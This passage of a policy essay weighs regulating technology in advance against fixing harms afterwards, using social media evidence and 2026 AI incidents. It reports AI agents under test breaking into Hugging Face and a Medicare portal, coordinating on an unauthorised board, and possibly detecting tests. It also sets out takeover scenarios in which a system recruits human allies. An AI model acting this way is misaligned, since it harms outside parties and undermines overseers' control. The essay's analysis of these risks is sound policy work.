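Facebook reached selective colleges such as Harvard first, and these differ from community colleges in ways that could bias the comparison. The study controls for fixed differences between colleges and for steady trends. It also compares students at the same college in the same survey who had used Facebook for different lengths of time, and finds more harm with longer use. However, the data are students' own reports, and Facebook in 2005 was a simpler product than today's video feeds. *thefacebook and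 mental health trends* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, counts this among the few studies in the field whose design may support causal conclusions, and describes much of the rest as suffering from "hopeless confounding".

Experiments have found effects in the same direction. In three of them, researchers paid randomly chosen people to use social media less for one to twelve weeks, and participants reported feeling better. Hunt Allcott and colleagues later paid much larger groups to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. These gains are small, and the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Braghieri and colleagues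 say their result does not mean that social media is harmful on balance, since it also helps people keep in touch. Other economists have linked the spread of Twitter and the Russian network VK to increases in hate crimes.

When the evidence arrived matters as much as the size of the effect. Facebook opened in 2004, the Senate held a hearing on social media and mental health in late 2021, and the college study appeared in 2022. By then 4.3 billion people had social media accounts, so the harm, though small on average, had spread widely before anyone measured it well. A regulator in 2006 who required evidence of concrete harm before acting would have found none.

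Regulating in advance might not have worked better. In 2004 officials worried about piracy and strangers contacting children, and hardly anyone proposed testing whether seeing other people's social lives would make users envious, so a licensing board would probably have approved Facebook. Researchers learned how it affected students only because the company happened to admit colleges at different times. A rule requiring large services to launch in stages and share data could have produced similar evidence years earlier without banning anything.

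### What Congress did about it

Congress wrote one advance rule for children early on, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Little followed for two decades, until Congress added a sex-trafficking exception to Section 230 in 2018. In 2025 it required platforms to remove, within 48 hours, intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. A broader bill on children's safety passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse.

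Larry Sonsini, a corporate lawyer who advised Google and Netscape in the 1990s, still thinks light-touch regulation was necessary. In the Daily Journal's *As lawyers and lawmakers tackle AI, the 1990s loom large* (2024), he described disinformation and young people's dependence on their phones as harms that were "hard to foresee at the time". That explains the absence of rules in 1998 better than in 2018. The California verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive features came in March 2026, 22 years after Facebook launched.

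*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that AI is now harder to govern because Congress never properly regulated the personal data, cloud services and app stores that AI developers rely on. The idea comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for hasty fixes that make every later change harder. A law about a few frontier models would leave those existing problems in place.

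The federal government showed in 2026 that it can act quickly without Congress. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart consider this less accountable than a statute and want a new expert agency. A defender of light-touch regulation could answer that Congress left social media alone because the evidence was mixed and voters liked the product. Either way, correcting AI's harms afterwards will probably take a long time.

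### Fears that did not come true

The record also includes exaggerated fears, which Thierer (2013) examined in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, a study of how appeals to fear work in cases including violent media and cybersecurity. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but no cyberattack has since done damage on that scale in the United States. In July 1995 *Time* magazine ran a cover story on online pornography that relied on an undergraduate's study, which other researchers quickly discredited. Seven months later Congress passed the ban on indecent material that the Supreme Court struck down.

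Kapoor and Narayanan add two early attempts at regulation that they consider mistakes. After the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly help a crime. The government also limited exports of strong encryption, and officials opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of the export limits, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

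The encryption rule shows that the harm from a bad rule can also be hard to correct. To comply with it, American companies gave foreign customers software with deliberately weakened encryption. In 2015, about fifteen years after the government relaxed the rule, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption, which left their visitors open to attack.

Some technologies never recover from early regulation. Goldman's example in the Daily Journal is digital audio tape, which could make near-perfect copies of music. It alarmed record companies, met legal obstacles and faded from the consumer market. Goldman blames the rules, though the machines were also expensive. Thierer's core argument in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation* is that nobody can count the products that an early rule prevented. If policy always follows fear of the worst case, Thierer writes,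 "best-case scenarios will never come about".

Successful precautions are just as hard to see. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more fixing computer programs that might have failed when the year changed to 2000, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the work had succeeded, but others noticed that countries that had prepared much less also had few failures. Feared harms that never happened therefore include both false alarms and harms that people prevented, and it is often impossible to tell which is which.

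### AI agents in outside systems

In summer 2026, frontier AI had its first serious test of whether harms can be corrected afterwards. OpenAI was testing AI agents on security tasks when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and kept coordinating after they had found the answers to their test. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July and was published on 26 August, 44 days after that period ended.

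Other disclosures took longer. An OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Australia's Medicare system in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic also reported incidents. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which experiments went wrong. The reporting deadlines in the new state laws would shorten these delays for incidents serious enough to qualify.

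OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is quick by the standards of the internet. An outside account of the Hugging Face break-in took less than two months to appear, while a convincing study of Facebook's effect on students took 18 years. As far as public reports show, no incident came near the scale of disaster that the state laws address.

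The repairs mostly concern containment, and researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR, the testing organisation that employs two of the three investigators, wants companies to log incidents systematically and find out what in the training led to the behaviour. If the cause lies in how companies train models, better containment will not remove it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies.

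MacCarthy and Beier point to a kind of harm that has no precedent in the internet era. AI agents harmed Hugging Face during research, before the models had been released to the public. Light-touch policy assumes that customers can leave, that a company can withdraw a bad product, and that a court can later punish the company for selling it. Hugging Face was not a customer and had no say in the test. MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law must cover development as well as release.

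### Harms that nobody could undo

These incidents were small enough to investigate and repair. Some researchers expect a different kind of harm, in which AI systems take control and people can no longer stop them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, has given the starkest numbers. In lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his estimate that the chance of this within three years is "something like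 a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the one-year figure. If both numbers assume the same pace, the yearly risk would have to rise to about 25% in the second and third years, since

0.90 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.51

is the chance of getting through all three. Hinton, who hosted the lectures, said that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*.

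*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI or the government was the problem. Systems can also detect tests and change their behaviour, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour later. Defenders against a worm had a fixed opponent and could take years to respond, whereas the harm from such an AI system would include losing the ability to respond.

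Many experts disagree, and no study like the one on Facebook can settle the question, because the event has not happened. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is something like a separate, superintelligent species. They think AI can transform society, as electricity did, while remaining a technology that people control. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly, which leaves time to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI might automate AI research and intend to measure whether it does. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

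The two camps are partly talking about different dangers. Slow adoption limits how quickly AI can replace accountants, but Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. An AI system that had escaped control presumably would not have to wait either. The numbers from Toronto are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of similar forecasts to check them against. Thierer has accepted elsewhere that some precaution may be justified against harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. By that test, the disagreement is about whether the danger from AI is real and near enough to qualify.

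### How much safety would pay for the rules

Even a low chance of an irreversible disaster can justify rules if they are cheap and work. Suppose a set of rules cuts economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year for ten years. That is a little below the effect of the French labour rules and half of the generous estimate for the GDPR. Output is 0.05% lower than it would have been in the first year, 0.10% lower in the second, and 0.50% lower in the tenth. Over the decade the loss adds up to

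0.05% × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 2.75%

of one year's output. If the economy then returns to its old path, that is the whole cost.

If it never catches up, output stays 0.5% lower for ever. Economists value future losses with a discount rate, which makes a loss count for less the later it comes. Economic growth works the other way, because 0.5% of a larger economy is a larger loss. If the discount rate exceeds growth by 3 points, the permanent loss is worth

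0.5% ÷ 0.03 ≈ 16.7%

of one year's output, and the total cost is about 19%.

Now suppose the rules guard against a disaster that would cost ten years' output, or 1,000% of one year's. If output recovers from the effect of the rules, they are worth their cost if they lower the disaster's probability by at least 2.75 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.3 percentage points. If output doesn't recover, they must lower it by about 2 points. The 2-point figure values the loss from the rules as of year ten, so it suits a disaster that would strike around then. For a disaster that could strike now, the loss from the rules discounted to today is about 15% of a year's output, so they must lower the probability by about 1.5 points.

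The answer depends heavily on the growth effect, which the next table varies.

| Cut in annual growth for ten years (points) | Cost if output recovers | Risk the rules must remove (points) | Cost if output never recovers | Risk the rules must remove (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 0.06 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 2.75% | 0.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.6 | 39% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 2.8 | 194% | 19 |

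Rules with a permanent cost of 0.05 points a year are justified only if they cut the risk of disaster by at least 2 percentage points. Somebody who puts that risk at 10% needs the rules to remove a fifth of it, while somebody who puts it at 1% can't justify them at all. Somebody who puts it at 0.1% should reject the same rules even if they worked perfectly and output recovered. If the disaster cost one year's output instead of ten, every requirement in the table would be ten times higher.

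The damage could be estimated better. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would improve estimates of a disaster's cost more than estimates of its probability, which experts disagree about most.

The table also leaves out the benefits of AI that rules might delay. Suppose AI would add 1 percentage point a year to growth for ten years, and a pause postpones all of this by one year. Output would then be 1% lower in each of ten years before it catches up, a total loss of 10% of one year's output. To be worth it, the pause must remove one percentage point of risk, and a five-year pause must remove five. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman make a broader version of this complaint in the R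 Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They attack a bill that would pause advanced AI development indefinitely and provide for prison sentences of up to 20 years. They contrast the bill with projected spending of $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032.

A pause of that kind and a duty to publish a safety plan therefore belong in different rows. The state laws on frontier AI cost so little that the figure in the top row is probably too high for them, but they may also reduce risk very little. Christiano wants far more than published plans. Asked about the companies' work on better algorithms, he said "they should stop that right now".

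### Rules that fail and rivals who ignore them

A rule that slows growth without reducing risk is a net loss, however small the slowdown. This could happen if a developer published a good safety framework but trained its models exactly as before. The less likely a rule is to work, the more risk it must remove when it does. If output never recovers, a rule with a one-in-four chance of working must remove about 8 points of risk when it works to be worth the same 0.05 points of growth.

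Rivals the rules don't cover can also cancel the benefit. Suppose the total risk is 10 points and the rules halve the part that comes from the developers they cover.

- If covered developers account for 6 of the 10 points, the rules remove 3 and pay for themselves even at the permanent cost.
- If they account for 2, the rules remove 1, which is enough only if output recovers.
- If they account for 6, but customers and researchers move to rivals abroad and raise the risk there by 3, the rules remove nothing.

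Critics of restrictions think the last case is close to the truth. In the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026), Mark Dalton argues that fear of openly released models is helping China gain ground. Kapoor and Narayanan say that rivals, especially governments, can match frontier capabilities within months, so controls on who may have the technology would have to keep getting stricter to remain effective.

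A few months may still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. The argument from rivals is also weaker for accidents in a developer's own tests, because a safer laboratory in California prevents break-ins caused by its own tests whatever laboratories in Beijing do. The argument is strongest for misuse, because an attacker can pick the model with the fewest safeguards.

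### Resilience

Kapoor and his co-authors conclude instead that if dangerous capabilities will spread through rivals anyway, a country should make itself harder to hurt. They call this resilience, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's essays give examples, including paying experts to find flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none at all, so the objection about rivals does not apply to them. They also place few limits on what AI companies may build.

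People who otherwise disagree about regulation want similar attention paid to the risks of AI in the industries that use it. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that managing risks in those industries matters as much as managing frontier models, and that developers cannot manage the risks alone. At the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

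But somebody has to pay for resilience and organise it across thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government has done little, and blame procedures that let too many people block action. They add that both sides of the debate support transparency and auditing requirements and legal protection for safety researchers, yet they have seen no concrete federal action on these either. Their alternative to advance rules therefore requires Congress, which took decades to act on social media, to act before the harm arrives.

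Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. Better-defended computers would have made the summer's break-ins harder, whoever or whatever was attacking. Christiano fears a system that sets officials, companies and the public against one another. Spreading the defence across thousands of institutions could help against such a system, because no single failure would bring the defence down, but it could also be a weakness, because those institutions would have to agree on what was happening before they could respond.
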